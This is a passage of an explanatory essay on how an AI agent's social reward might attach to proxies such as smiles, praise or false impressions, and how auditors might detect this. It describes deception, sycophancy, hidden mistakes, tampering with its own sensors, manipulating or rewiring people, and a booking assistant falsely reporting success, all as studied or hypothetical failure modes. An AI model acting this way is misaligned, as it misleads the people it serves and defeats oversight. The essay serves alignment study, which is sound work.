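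**Praise in words.** If the agent learns approval through conversation, as Byrnes suggests, its successes will often end with somebody saying "great!" An agent that communicates only by text may get no other sign of approval. An agent whose reward became attached to praise would learn to fish for compliments, favour users who give thanks readily and choose tasks that look impressive. With more freedom, it could arrange for another program to send the praise.

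An agent whose reward has attached to **momentary pleasure** values the feeling rather than the cue. A forced smile would not satisfy it, and it might try to find out whether Zoe is really pleased. The circuit's input is a feeling at a particular moment, which favors this concept over more reflective ones. Momentary pleasure is roughly the intended concept if the company wanted only Sympathy Reward, but it is a proxy if the company wanted the agent to respect what people would choose. An agent that values pleasure alone would keep quiet about the mistake to spare Zoe's feelings. In the extreme case that Byrnes describes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, it would strap everyone to tables on heroin drips.

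**Pleasure at a false impression.** Zoe's pleasure in the budget is real, but it rests on her belief that the figures are right. People can approve only of what they think the agent has done, so good work and work that merely looks good earn the same reward until someone spots the difference. A capable agent with this attachment would spend its effort on presentation and hide the mistake. Byrnes gives the example of asking an AGI for a plan to keep a superintelligence safe. If its goal is to please people with the answer in the short term, it will try to convince them the plan is good. He thinks people are easy enough to convince of bad plans, because specialists in the field constantly disagree and cannot all be right.

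The reward may have become attached to **the agent's own belief that people are pleased**. Every social reward passes through the agent's estimate of what someone feels, so this belief, unlike any other candidate, has been present on every rewarded occasion, even when the agent was mistaken. An agent attached to this belief would protect it by leaving Zoe's next email unopened or reading her irritation as banter. A capable agent that can't simply choose its beliefs can still influence the evidence behind them, and it might alter its own camera feed. An agent attached to Zoe's pleasure would reject that plan because it can foresee that it wouldn't make Zoe any happier.

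**Informed approval** is the approval Zoe would still give if she knew what the agent had done and why. It is the furthest from anything a sensor can detect, because the agent has to imagine her reaction to facts she doesn't have. An agent attached to this concept would tell her about the mistake and put up with her annoyance. Even this attachment is dangerous if the agent cares about obtaining approval and is free to change the person who gives it, because making her less demanding may be the easiest way to get it. Hibbard admitted this error in 2012, and Byrnes raises the same worry about a superintelligence that wants admiration and brainwashes people into becoming adoring fans.

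The reward can attach to more than one of these concepts. A thought assessor gives some weight to every concept that helps its predictions, just as a little fear spreads from the spider to the exercise bike. The auditors may find that most of the reward depends on Zoe's pleasure and a smaller part on her smile. That smaller part could matter a great deal if the agent were able to produce a billion smiles, even if it never matters in ordinary use.

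### When the cue beats the real thing

A cue can be more attractive than what it stands for. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In experiments published in 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck offered chicks a thin red rod with three white bands, and the rod drew about a quarter more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Ethologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus. In 1983, Gwynne and Rentz described male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles, whose colour and dimpled glass resemble a female's wing cases.

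These animals resemble a brain-like agent with frozen classifiers only in that their detectors are fixed. The gull chick didn't design the rod, but a planning agent could search for whatever activates its detector most strongly, and there is no reason to expect that to be a human face.

The smile is also a less reliable sign of pleasure than Hibbard supposed. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) examined the common assumption that people can readily infer someone's emotional state from their facial movements. According to *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, a summary by the review's publisher, APS, they reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and concluded that typical study designs miss real-life differences in how people convey and interpret emotion. People smile when happy more often than chance would predict,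 but they also smile for other reasons and can be happy without smiling.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, published in 2021, used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. Happiness was one of only three emotions, along with fear and surprise, that the actors portrayed with moderate reliability and specificity. Because the actors were performing, the photographs don't establish what people do when they feel happy, only what they do to convey happiness.

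A larger experiment from 2024, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, recorded reactions to 2,185 evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The average expression in response to each video predicted the average reported experience very accurately. Individual expressions varied widely, partly because people felt different things. An auditor can accept both this result and Barrett's criticism. Averaged over thousands of people, smiles would be an excellent guide to pleasure, so a reward attached to smiles would look well calibrated, even though Zoe's smile on a particular afternoon might be very weak evidence of how she feels.

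Byrnes's circuit uses how pleasant a feeling seems and ignores finer distinctions between emotions. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) describes cross-cultural studies in which people labelled facial expressions in their own words. They did not agree on which emotion a face showed, but they did agree on its arousal and its valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling looked. The circuit would therefore rely on what observers read most consistently. That consistency doesn't prove accuracy, because observers from every culture could misread a forced smile in the same way.

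Neuroscience hasn't established what people's own social rewards attach to either. In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 experiments that used the term "social reward", 276 of them on people. Smiles served as a reward in 39% of the human studies, feedback about the participant in 22%, and gestures of approval, such as a thumbs-up, in 13%. The reward appeared on a screen in 79% of the human studies and was a physically present person in only 8%, whereas 85% of the animal studies used another live animal. If a brain scan shows a response to a photograph of a smiling stranger, who isn't actually pleased with anyone, the result fits a reward for smiles as well as it fits a reward for other people's pleasure.

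### Machines trained on smiles and thumbs-up

No one has trained a brain-like agent on approval, but engineers have trained other systems on signs of it. In 2018, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues filmed a small group of viewers looking at sketches produced by a neural network (*Learning via Social Awareness*). They then adjusted the network towards sketches predicted to bring more positive expressions. New viewers rated the resulting drawings higher, and their facial expressions were significantly more positive.

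This is a limited success for Hibbard. The network could only draw, so the only way to get a smile was to draw something people liked. Yudkowsky's objection concerns systems that have other ways to get smiles.

Language models can also get approval by deceiving users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. A booking assistant, for example, learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Further safety training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers wrote the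 gullible users into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would fall for such tactics, but it does show that a reward for approval is enough for models to learn them.

A milder version of the problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, after users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, but small-scale trials suggested that users liked it. Because OpenAI changed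 several things at once, the episode does not establish that the ratings signal was the cause.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured flattery more systematically in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 study of 11 leading models. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when a user described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. *ELEPHANT*, another 2025 study from the same group, gave models each side of a moral conflict separately. In 48% of cases, the models told both sides they were in the right.

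These figures describe models of 2025 and will have changed since. They also describe behaviour, and language models learn much of their behaviour by imitating human text, so flattery in a chatbot does not show which concept a reward has attached to. But the participants' satisfaction is relevant to anyone auditing a social reward because, as far as the study could tell, they really did prefer the flattering answers and were not just being polite. An auditor who proved only that an agent's reward tracked genuine pleasure would have ruled out fake smiles but not flattery.

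### Coming across as honest

An agent can win approval through flattery or through a reputation for virtue. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes asks how an agent might come to take pride in a virtue such as honesty. He describes two routes, which he regards as the ends of a spectrum, and uses the example of Bob, a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the person-first route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities think knowing about wine is impressive. Their pleasure when he talks about wine gives him Approval Reward. He learns to imagine their approval even when they are absent, and eventually he feels proud of his expertise. On the desire-first route, Bob loves drinking wine. Meeting another enthusiast excites him, his excitement turns into admiration for them, and he becomes proud of being the kind of man such a person would admire.

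An engineer using the person-first route could choose whose approval the agent cares about, a person Byrnes calls Hugh, but couldn't choose which aspect of that approval the agent will learn from. Some of the occasions when Hugh approves of the agent would involve honesty and others wouldn't, but all of them would involve Hugh expressing approval. Byrnes expects the agent to become interested in how it comes across to Hugh, and to be willing to lie and cheat to make a good impression.

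Byrnes also doubts that engineers could freeze the agent's motives after it discovers honest ways of earning approval but before it discovers sneaky ones, because he thinks "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty. A predictive learning algorithm keeps forecasting what will happen next, and Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the agent comes across to him, often regardless of whether it was honest.

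This argument is based on how learning algorithms tend to work, and Byrnes offers no experiment to support it. The agent might instead learn honesty first. An agent too weak to deceive anyone can seem honest only by being honest, and the simplest rule for it to learn might be to report what it believes. Byrnes's ordering holds if the agent gets good at predicting Hugh's reactions before it learns such a rule. Experiments on small agents might provide some evidence, but a much larger agent might not learn the two concepts in the same order.

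Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. He would give the agent an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. Neither would make it safe by itself, since any agent with goals has reason to avoid confusion. He hopes that, combined with Approval Reward, they would make the agent proud of being honest and clear with other people. He explains his own scrupulousness about honesty this way, and admits that the idea may appeal to him because it is familiar.

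Byrnes is unsure how the combination works. One possibility is the admiration that Bob feels for other enthusiasts. Another is some kind of cross-talk, in which the agent's own delight in an idea affects how it thinks others see it for sharing that idea. He used to attribute this effect to a mistaken assumption that other people share one's tastes. He has moved away from that explanation, partly because a very intelligent agent would soon correct the mistake and might then lose its honesty. He concedes that the scheme looks "crazy and convoluted" as a way to make an honest machine.

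Auditors would still need the list of proxies under the desire-first route. Byrnes would have the agent seek approval from real people, partly because they are the people it is supposed to inform, so an agent built to his plan could both take pride in honesty and want to seem honest. Auditors would also have to examine the non-social reward for resolving confusion and find out whether it had made the agent honest with people or only fond of puzzles.

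### Who counts as a person

Each candidate on the list also does not specify whose smile, pleasure or approval is involved. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* divides the possible mistakes into false positives, where the agent extends sympathy to things that do not merit it, and false negatives, where it withholds sympathy from those who do.

Dolls and pictures are the obvious false positives. Yudkowsky points out in *Magical Categories* that most people would say the *Mona Lisa* is smiling, even though she is only paint. That description is correct, but a reward circuit would be wrong to count the smile. He also imagines a tiny artificial agent whose happiness counter someone has set to an enormous number. If the reward accepted that agent as a person, the reward from running copies of it might outweigh the reward from anything that could happen to human beings.

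Animals are harder because people disagree about them, and only some people care about the feelings of flies, for example. The boundary of who counts can also move in adulthood. Byrnes describes someone who regards bees as little automatons until he reads a blog post, or his friends start to care about bees, and he comes to care too. An auditor cannot settle who counts by inspecting the agent's face detector, because the detector provides only a starting point, and learning and social influence can shift the boundary in either direction. Before calling any boundary an error, the company would have to decide which animals it wanted the agent to care about.

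False negatives are more dangerous for people and harder to notice. When an agent overlooks somebody, there is no reward, no reaction and perhaps no log entry. If its reward depends on visible expressions, it will tend to overlook people whose faces show less, including some people with facial paralysis. This could put whole populations at a disadvantage. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* found many facial expressions in Japan to be more nuanced than those in North America and Europe, so a detector tuned on Americans might register less pleasure and less distress in Japanese users.

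Motivation can also create false negatives, since an agent that finds suffering unpleasant has a reason to look away. Hibbard's worry about average happiness shows how a powerful agent could go much further. If the agent's reward rises with the average mood of the people it counts, it gains whenever an unhappy person drops out of the count, whether it has ignored that person or killed them.

### Why people often care about more than flattery

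If Byrnes is right about the brain, humans already have a circuit with all these weaknesses. Plenty of people enjoy flattery, but many also admit mistakes that nobody would have found, and Hibbard was presumably telling the truth when he said that a recording of his wife would not satisfy him. Any account of how social rewards go wrong has to allow for these cases.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes describes a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following the rules. Byrnes predicts that the robot will learn a "desire to be noticed following the rules", with a deceptive streak, because each reward came after the owner noticed it doing so. He thinks Approval Reward works differently in people because it also responds to their own thoughts. Someone considering hiding a mistake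 may imagine a friend's disapproval, which is unpleasant immediately, even if the friend could never find out. Byrnes believes that Approval Reward responds to thoughts like this thousands of times a day, often when nobody else is around.

If so, people have an inner signal that favours informed approval over a good impression. The imagined friend knows everything the person knows, so the person can't deceive her. Byrnes observes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that people can even care how they would appear to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Because a cartoon character doesn't exist, someone who wants to be worthy of its respect can't gain anything by trying to brainwash it.

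Byrnes was not easily convinced by his own argument, and he presents it as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist suspects that honesty depends on a slight chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being exposed and ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies with no realistic chance of exposure, so it might never imagine being caught. The pessimist adds that people start behaving in strange or harmful ways when they have no social contact or hold unchecked power over others.

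The optimist replies that fear of exposure doesn't fit the facts. Byrnes worries about lying even to people who would hardly mind, and he is willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right. On this view, he wants to protect his picture of himself as honest and correct. As for power, the optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while governing Singapore for 30 years. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

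His evidence is thin, mostly one man's introspection and one politician's career. The broader observation that many people care about more than flattery is much better supported, and it counts against the claim that a social reward must always end up attached to its nearest cue. But those people grew up among others of roughly equal power, who could catch them out and could not easily be rewired. An artificial agent might have the same circuit without that upbringing, and no human example shows which concept its reward would attach to.

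## What the training record can and cannot show

Suppose the company has logged every image and sound the agent received during training, along with every signal from the Steering Subsystem and every reward. The auditors hope to learn from this log whether the reward has attached to smiles or to pleasure. They can do so only if the log contains episodes where the two hypotheses predict different things, and it may not contain any.

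Bayes' rule shows how much the log can contribute:

P(pleasure | log) / P(smiles | log) = [P(log | pleasure) / P(log | smiles)] × [P(pleasure) / P(smiles)]

The last term is the prior odds, which are the auditors' odds before they open the log. The middle term, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the log is under each hypothesis. If people in training smiled when, and only when, they were pleased, each entry is equally probable under both hypotheses. The ratio is then 1, and the auditors' odds would stay the same even with ten million more episodes of the same kind.

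### A coin that never moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created this situation in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that had learned to seek the coin would have earned the same rewards as one that had learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

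An auditor could not have found the problem in the training log, because the reward code was correct and every reward came from a coin. Even test scores could mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained in the same way did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it. It still collected randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels, which could be mistaken for partial success. A baseline agent collected them in 55.50%, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

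No fixed share of unusual training episodes is enough for every task. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. In a harder case, an agent in a maze learned to run to the top right corner, where the cheese always was, and kept using location as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large region.

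Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Across 950 images from the game, the critic gave its highest values at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different proxies from the same experience. In a brain-like agent, the critic's counterpart is the assessor that predicts reward, so auditors could misjudge the agent's behaviour even if they knew exactly what that assessor valued.

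These experiments are five years old, and the agents were small networks playing arcade games. They show that a correct reward and a flawless training record can produce the wrong goal, but not how often this would happen in an agent with a rich world model. The game rewarded the coin wherever it was, so moving the coin during training taught the agent the intended goal, but the company's Steering Subsystem may be unable to detect pleasure the way the game detected the coin.

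### An invented example with 100 forced smiles

Suppose the log contains 10,000 episodes. In 9,900 of them, the other person smiles if and only if she is pleased. In the remaining 100, she smiles without being pleased. What a thought assessor learns from those 100 episodes depends on where its ground-truth signal comes from.

If an innate smile detector supplies the signal, it reports pleasure in all 100 cases. If human raters supply it, suppose the smile fools them in 30 of the 100. The company might also ask the people themselves, and we can assume they answer honestly. The table gives the number of errors an assessor would make if it followed each concept perfectly.

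| Concept the assessor follows | Smile detector supplies the signal | Raters supply it | People report their own feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smile | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Real pleasure | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| What the rater believes | 70 | 0 | 30 |

With the smile detector, an assessor that followed pleasure would receive 100 corrections, each pushing it towards the smile. Training for twice as long would double the number of corrections. More data therefore strengthens the proxy. Forced smiles make the problem worse, though auditors might have hoped they would expose it.

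The raters do better, but they introduce a new proxy. Suppose each label has a 1% chance of not matching the concept it tracks. Each extra error then divides a hypothesis's odds by 99. Pleasure makes 40 fewer errors than the smile, so the log favours it by 99^40, or roughly 10^80, to 1. Auditors who compared only those two concepts would feel certain that the labels tracked pleasure, even though the log favours "what the rater believes" over pleasure by about 10^60 to 1.

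An overall accuracy figure would hide all this. Measured against the raters' labels, an assessor that followed smiles would be right in 99.3% of episodes, one that followed pleasure in 99.7%, and one that followed the rater's belief in 100%. The log also doesn't mark the 100 forced smiles, so to find them the auditors need evidence about how people felt that did not come from the detector or the raters.

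Whatever process supplies the labels, the concept "what this process will report" fits them perfectly. Honest self-reports remove the penalty for following pleasure, but they add none for following "what she will say she felt". The likelihood ratio between these two concepts is therefore 1, so the auditors are back to their prior odds.

The record is more useful for detecting a bad attachment than for confirming a good one. If the auditors find that a smile detector supplied the labels, and that the assessor was corrected each time it failed to respond to a forced smile, they have strong evidence that training favoured the proxy. A record without such corrections cannot rule out any concept that fits the labels.

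### The human simulator

The problem of an assessor that follows the rater's belief is very similar to one in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and chooses plans by predicting what a camera will show. Some plans would let the diamond disappear while the camera went on showing it. To predict the camera's picture correctly in those cases, the AI's prediction model must somehow represent the tampering. The researchers therefore want to train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People supply the correct answers for situations they can understand.

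One reporter that would do well in training is the direct translator, which converts the prediction model's inferences into human terms. Another is the human simulator, which answers with its prediction of what a person watching the video would conclude. The two agree whenever the person is right, so they have identical training loss if the people supplying answers never make a mistake. If those people do make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it copies the mistakes and the direct translator does not. Once the AI can deceive the people watching, the human simulator will report that everything is fine.

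An assessor trained by raters could likewise learn either to translate the world model's own representation of Zoe's pleasure or to simulate what a rater would think on seeing her face. The 30 episodes in which the smile fooled the raters would favour the simulation.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers and then report what really happened. The company could similarly hire actors, who know when they are faking a smile. Either method would penalise an assessor that copied an ordinary observer, but one that reasoned like the most careful observer imaginable would detect the fakery and still pass. AI assistants could help people understand more, which would catch that assessor too. But the prediction model might still contain information that people could not work out even with help, unless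 they used far more computing power than it took to train the model.

Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers change when the prediction model's internal state changes, on the theory that a human simulator depends only on what the camera shows. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the human simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without containing any of the knowledge people wanted.

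These are worst-case arguments. ARC's researchers reject a training strategy as soon as somebody describes a plausible case in which it fails, so a rejected strategy might still work most of the time. They claim only that it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training, not that it would be the human simulator. They think it plausible at first sight that direct translation is the most natural way for a reporter to answer, because the prediction model already contains an understanding of the situation.

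The company's problem is easier than the report's in one respect, since people can understand a forced smile even when they fail to spot it. It is harder in another, because people may disagree about whether Zoe's approval was considered, whereas the report restricts itself to unambiguous facts, such as whether a diamond is in a room.

### Labels from the agent's own feelings

Byrnes's interoceptive concept finder does not need raters, because it learns from the agent's own pleasure signal, which nobody can corrupt by faking a smile. The auditors could check this part of the log and might find that the assessor's output matches the agent's pleasure almost perfectly.

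The assessor does not learn while the social reward is using it to read another person, so the log never contains the correct answer for anyone else. "Pleasure in anyone" therefore fits the log exactly as well as "my own pleasure, plus whatever looks like it in other people". Further training, however varied, cannot distinguish the two, because the design rules out the labels that would be needed.

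*Symbol Grounding & Human Social Instincts* describes a cringing assessor that learned from punches to the agent's own stomach. When the agent watches another man take a punch, the concept "his stomach is getting punched" activates a pattern in the world model that partly overlaps with the pattern for "my stomach is getting punched", so Byrnes expects a weaker cringe signal. Training set the assessor's response to the agent's own case, but its response to the other man depends on how much the patterns overlap, which nobody chose. For pleasure, the overlap might be large when other people show their feelings much as the agent does and small when they don't.

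The log contains some indirect evidence about other people, because the world model continues to learn from its predictions. Suppose the agent takes the waiter's smile for pleasure and then overhears him complaining in the kitchen. Its prediction has failed, and the world model may change what it infers from waiters' smiles. If the auditors found many such failures followed by better predictions, this would show that the agent had become better at anticipating what people do. But an agent might do that using a good theory of how waiters behave and still activate its pleasure concept at every smile.

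The agent's own past might include informative cases too. If it has a face and has ever smiled only out of politeness, its own pleasure signal correctly labelled that smile as one without pleasure. Its world model could learn from this that smiles are an unreliable sign of pleasure, but the auditors would still need to find out whether it applied this to anyone else's smiles.

### What the formal results prove

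In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask how much an observer could learn about an unknown reward function from unlimited data. They model the world as a finite set of states and actions. A transition is one step from a state, through an action, to the next state.

One of their theorems comes close to the company's situation. It concerns an observer who knows the exact total reward, discounted over time, for every episode that could occur. They prove that this information determines the reward function except for changes of two kinds:

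- **Potential shaping.** One can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount rate, and Φ is any function that gives each state a number, with zero for every starting or terminal state. The additions cancel out over a whole episode.
- **Masking of unreachable transitions.** The reward for any transition that no possible episode includes can take any value at all.

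A log that recorded the reward at every step would remove the uncertainty from potential shaping, but masking would remain. If forced smiles were impossible in the training environment, a reward function that valued them enormously would fit the data as well as one that ignored them. Strictly, the theorem covers only impossible transitions, because any possible forced smile would eventually appear in unlimited data. But if a log of 10,000 episodes happens to contain none, the auditors still can't tell the two reward functions apart.

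Another theorem covers rewards learned in one environment and used in another. It applies when the data reflect the reward only through the Q-function, which gives the expected total reward after each action. A learned reward can fit such data perfectly and still assign any expected reward to actions whose consequences differ in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, and the theorem would not apply to a log that listed the reward for every transition.

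Skalse and colleagues also explain that uncertainty about the reward function is harmless if every function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, an agent attached to smiles would be harmless in a world where smiles and pleasure always occurred together and the agent could not separate them. They also prove that combining two data sources reduces the uncertainty if each rules out reward functions that the other cannot. Their results assume that the observer is right about the process that produced the data, which is rarely quite true for human judgements. The theorems identify which differences between reward functions the data cannot reveal, but they do not show that an agent has learned the wrong reward.

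Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about observers who see only behaviour. They model an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour, and prove that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π. This holds trivially, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

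Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such absurd planners. An agent that sensibly tries to please people behaves exactly like one that wants to displease them and gets every decision backwards, and the second agent's description is hardly any longer. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the reasonable one. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable language. They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about what the agent wants or how rational it is, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation.

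The company's auditors have access to much more information than this observer. They have the code for the agent's learning and planning algorithms, which rules out most of the planners the theorem allows, and they can log the rewards directly. The theorem leaves open whether they can identify the attachment, but it does count against inferring it from warm behaviour without knowing how the agent plans.

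### Telling an open question from a biased one

The training log may fit two concepts equally well, or it may fit the wrong one better. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) separates these two problems. A training process is underspecified when it could return many models that perform equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Which one it returns is more or less arbitrary. A structural failure occurs when a proxy predicts the labels better than the intended concept does. The paper cites a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn marks around the lesions they thought were cancerous.

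If smiles and pleasure always coincide in training, the agent is underspecified, because the training record cannot show which of the two the reward has become attached to. Training with a smile detector and 100 forced smiles sets up a structural failure, because the detector rewards smiles even without pleasure, so training favors attaching the reward to smiles instead of pleasure.

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training models in ways that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. They did this for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The models scored about equally on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal what a model relies on. Even changing the seed could make a model rely on a different shortcut.

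The company could use this method to train several copies of its agent with different seeds. If some copies responded to forced smiles and others didn't, the auditors would know that the training data hadn't determined which concept the reward became attached to, and that a clean record for one copy was weak evidence about another. If every copy responded to forced smiles, then probably either the labels favoured the smile or the smile was easier for that architecture to learn. If every copy seemed to track pleasure, that would be encouraging, but they might all share a bias towards some other proxy that the auditors hadn't tested. Training several copies of a very large agent would also be expensive.

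### How far learning biases and chosen episodes help

An agent favours some of the concepts that fit its experience over others. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Colour and shape fit the training record equally well, yet the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. Auditors who knew about this bias could have predicted the result before the test. In Bayesian terms, knowing the bias makes the prior odds more accurate, which is valuable when the training record yields a likelihood ratio of 1.

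For social rewards, the known biases favor different concepts. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is simpler or brings more frequent feedback, and on both counts smiles would be easier to learn than considered approval. But programmers can build in helpful biases. The interoceptive concept finder, for example, cannot attach directly to a visible smile, however well smiles predict its signal. The auditors could measure other biases by training many small agents and counting how often they learn each concept, but a larger agent might find different concepts easy. A very small network probably could not simulate a rater's beliefs, for example, while an agent that understood people well might do so easily.

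Well-chosen episodes change the likelihood ratio itself. One episode can separate two concepts if they predict different signals and the label is right. Forced smiles separate smiles from pleasure, and insincere compliments separate praise from pleasure. To separate pleasure at a false impression from informed approval, the company could show people the agent's mistakes and record how they feel once they know everything. In principle, ten yes-or-no episodes with perfect labels could tell apart up to 1,024 concepts, but not any two that predict the same signal in all ten.

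*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how to find such episodes automatically. It calls a training level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly by the true goal. Ordinary training aims for the highest average reward but in practice stops slightly short of it. The paper proves that, when an episode's return ranges from 0 to 1, training can accept an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than this shortfall. The company's forced smiles make up 1% of its episodes, so even with perfect labels, training that stopped within 0.01 of the best average return could accept an agent attached to smiles. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this happening.

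The alternative from Abdel Sadek and colleagues uses regret, the gap between the agent's reward in a level and the highest reward possible there. An adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest. If a mouse in a maze runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, its true reward is within that margin of the best possible for any mixture of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training but did not always prevent it.

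The guarantee assumes that the company can train the agent in situations that distinguish the true goal from other goals, and that the reward in those situations reliably favours the true goal. A smile detector violates the second assumption. When a smile is forced, the detector's signal assigns no regret to an agent attached to smiles but a great deal to an agent attached to pleasure. The adversary would therefore keep producing forced smiles until the agent stopped caring about pleasure.

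With trustworthy labels, the company could eliminate many of the simpler proxies during training and have a record of doing so, but it could not eliminate concepts that match those labels in every situation it can stage. An agent attached to Zoe's informed approval might produce the same record as one willing to rewire Zoe until she approved of everything, because the company cannot safely give either agent the chance to rewire her.

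## Finding the intended concept in the world model

Labels in a training log can fit several concepts equally well, so the auditors have good reason to look for the concepts in the agent's world model. They cannot establish that the reward depends on approval until they have found the concept of approval there and can distinguish it from similar concepts. A learned model may not divide up the world as its programmers do, so the search may turn up one matching concept, several or none.

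### Five meanings of approval

Ruth shows her doctor a mole on her arm. He glances at it and tells her it is harmless. She smiles, thanks him and goes home relieved. The mole is an early melanoma, and he should have sent her for a biopsy.

Ruth's smile and thanks display approval, and her relief is a felt pleasure. She judges the act, his answer, to be good, and she judges the man who gave it to be a good doctor. If she knew what the mole was, she would think his answer terrible, so he does not have her approval on full information. Small changes to the story can change some of these five things without changing the others. In the table, a plus means the thing is present or favourable and a minus means it is not.

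| What happens | Display | Felt pleasure | Judgement of the act | Judgement of the doctor | Approval on full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wrongly reassures her, and she believes him | + | + | + | + | − |
| He wrongly reassures her, and she doubts him but thanks him politely | + | − | − | − | − |
| He correctly tells her that she needs a biopsy | − | − | + | + | + |
| He wrongly reassures her, and she believes him, though she has always thought him careless | + | + | + | − | − |

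Any two columns differ in at least one row, so recordings of all four visits could separate every pair. Recordings of the first visit alone would separate only the last column from the rest.

The company has to decide which column it wants before its auditors can look for it. If it worries about flattery, it will probably want approval on full information, which is also the hardest to find. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes that he does not know how to give a ruthlessly optimising agent a goal such as doing what an idealised version of us would want if we knew more. He thinks the goals he could install must be nearly atomic, concrete, backed by an immediate ground truth or related to people's feelings. Ruth's relief fits that description, but the verdict she would give on facts she has never heard fits it badly. The agent might never compute that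 verdict unless one of its plans depended on it.

### Why a good predictor might form the concept

An agent that learns by prediction has a reason to represent other people's minds. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) make this point about Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. A frustrated customer phrases her replies differently from a satisfied one, so a model that predicts text will probably do better if it represents how the customer feels. Ruth's opinion of her doctor affects whether she comes back, takes his advice and recommends him to her sister, so an agent could use a single representation of that opinion to predict all three.

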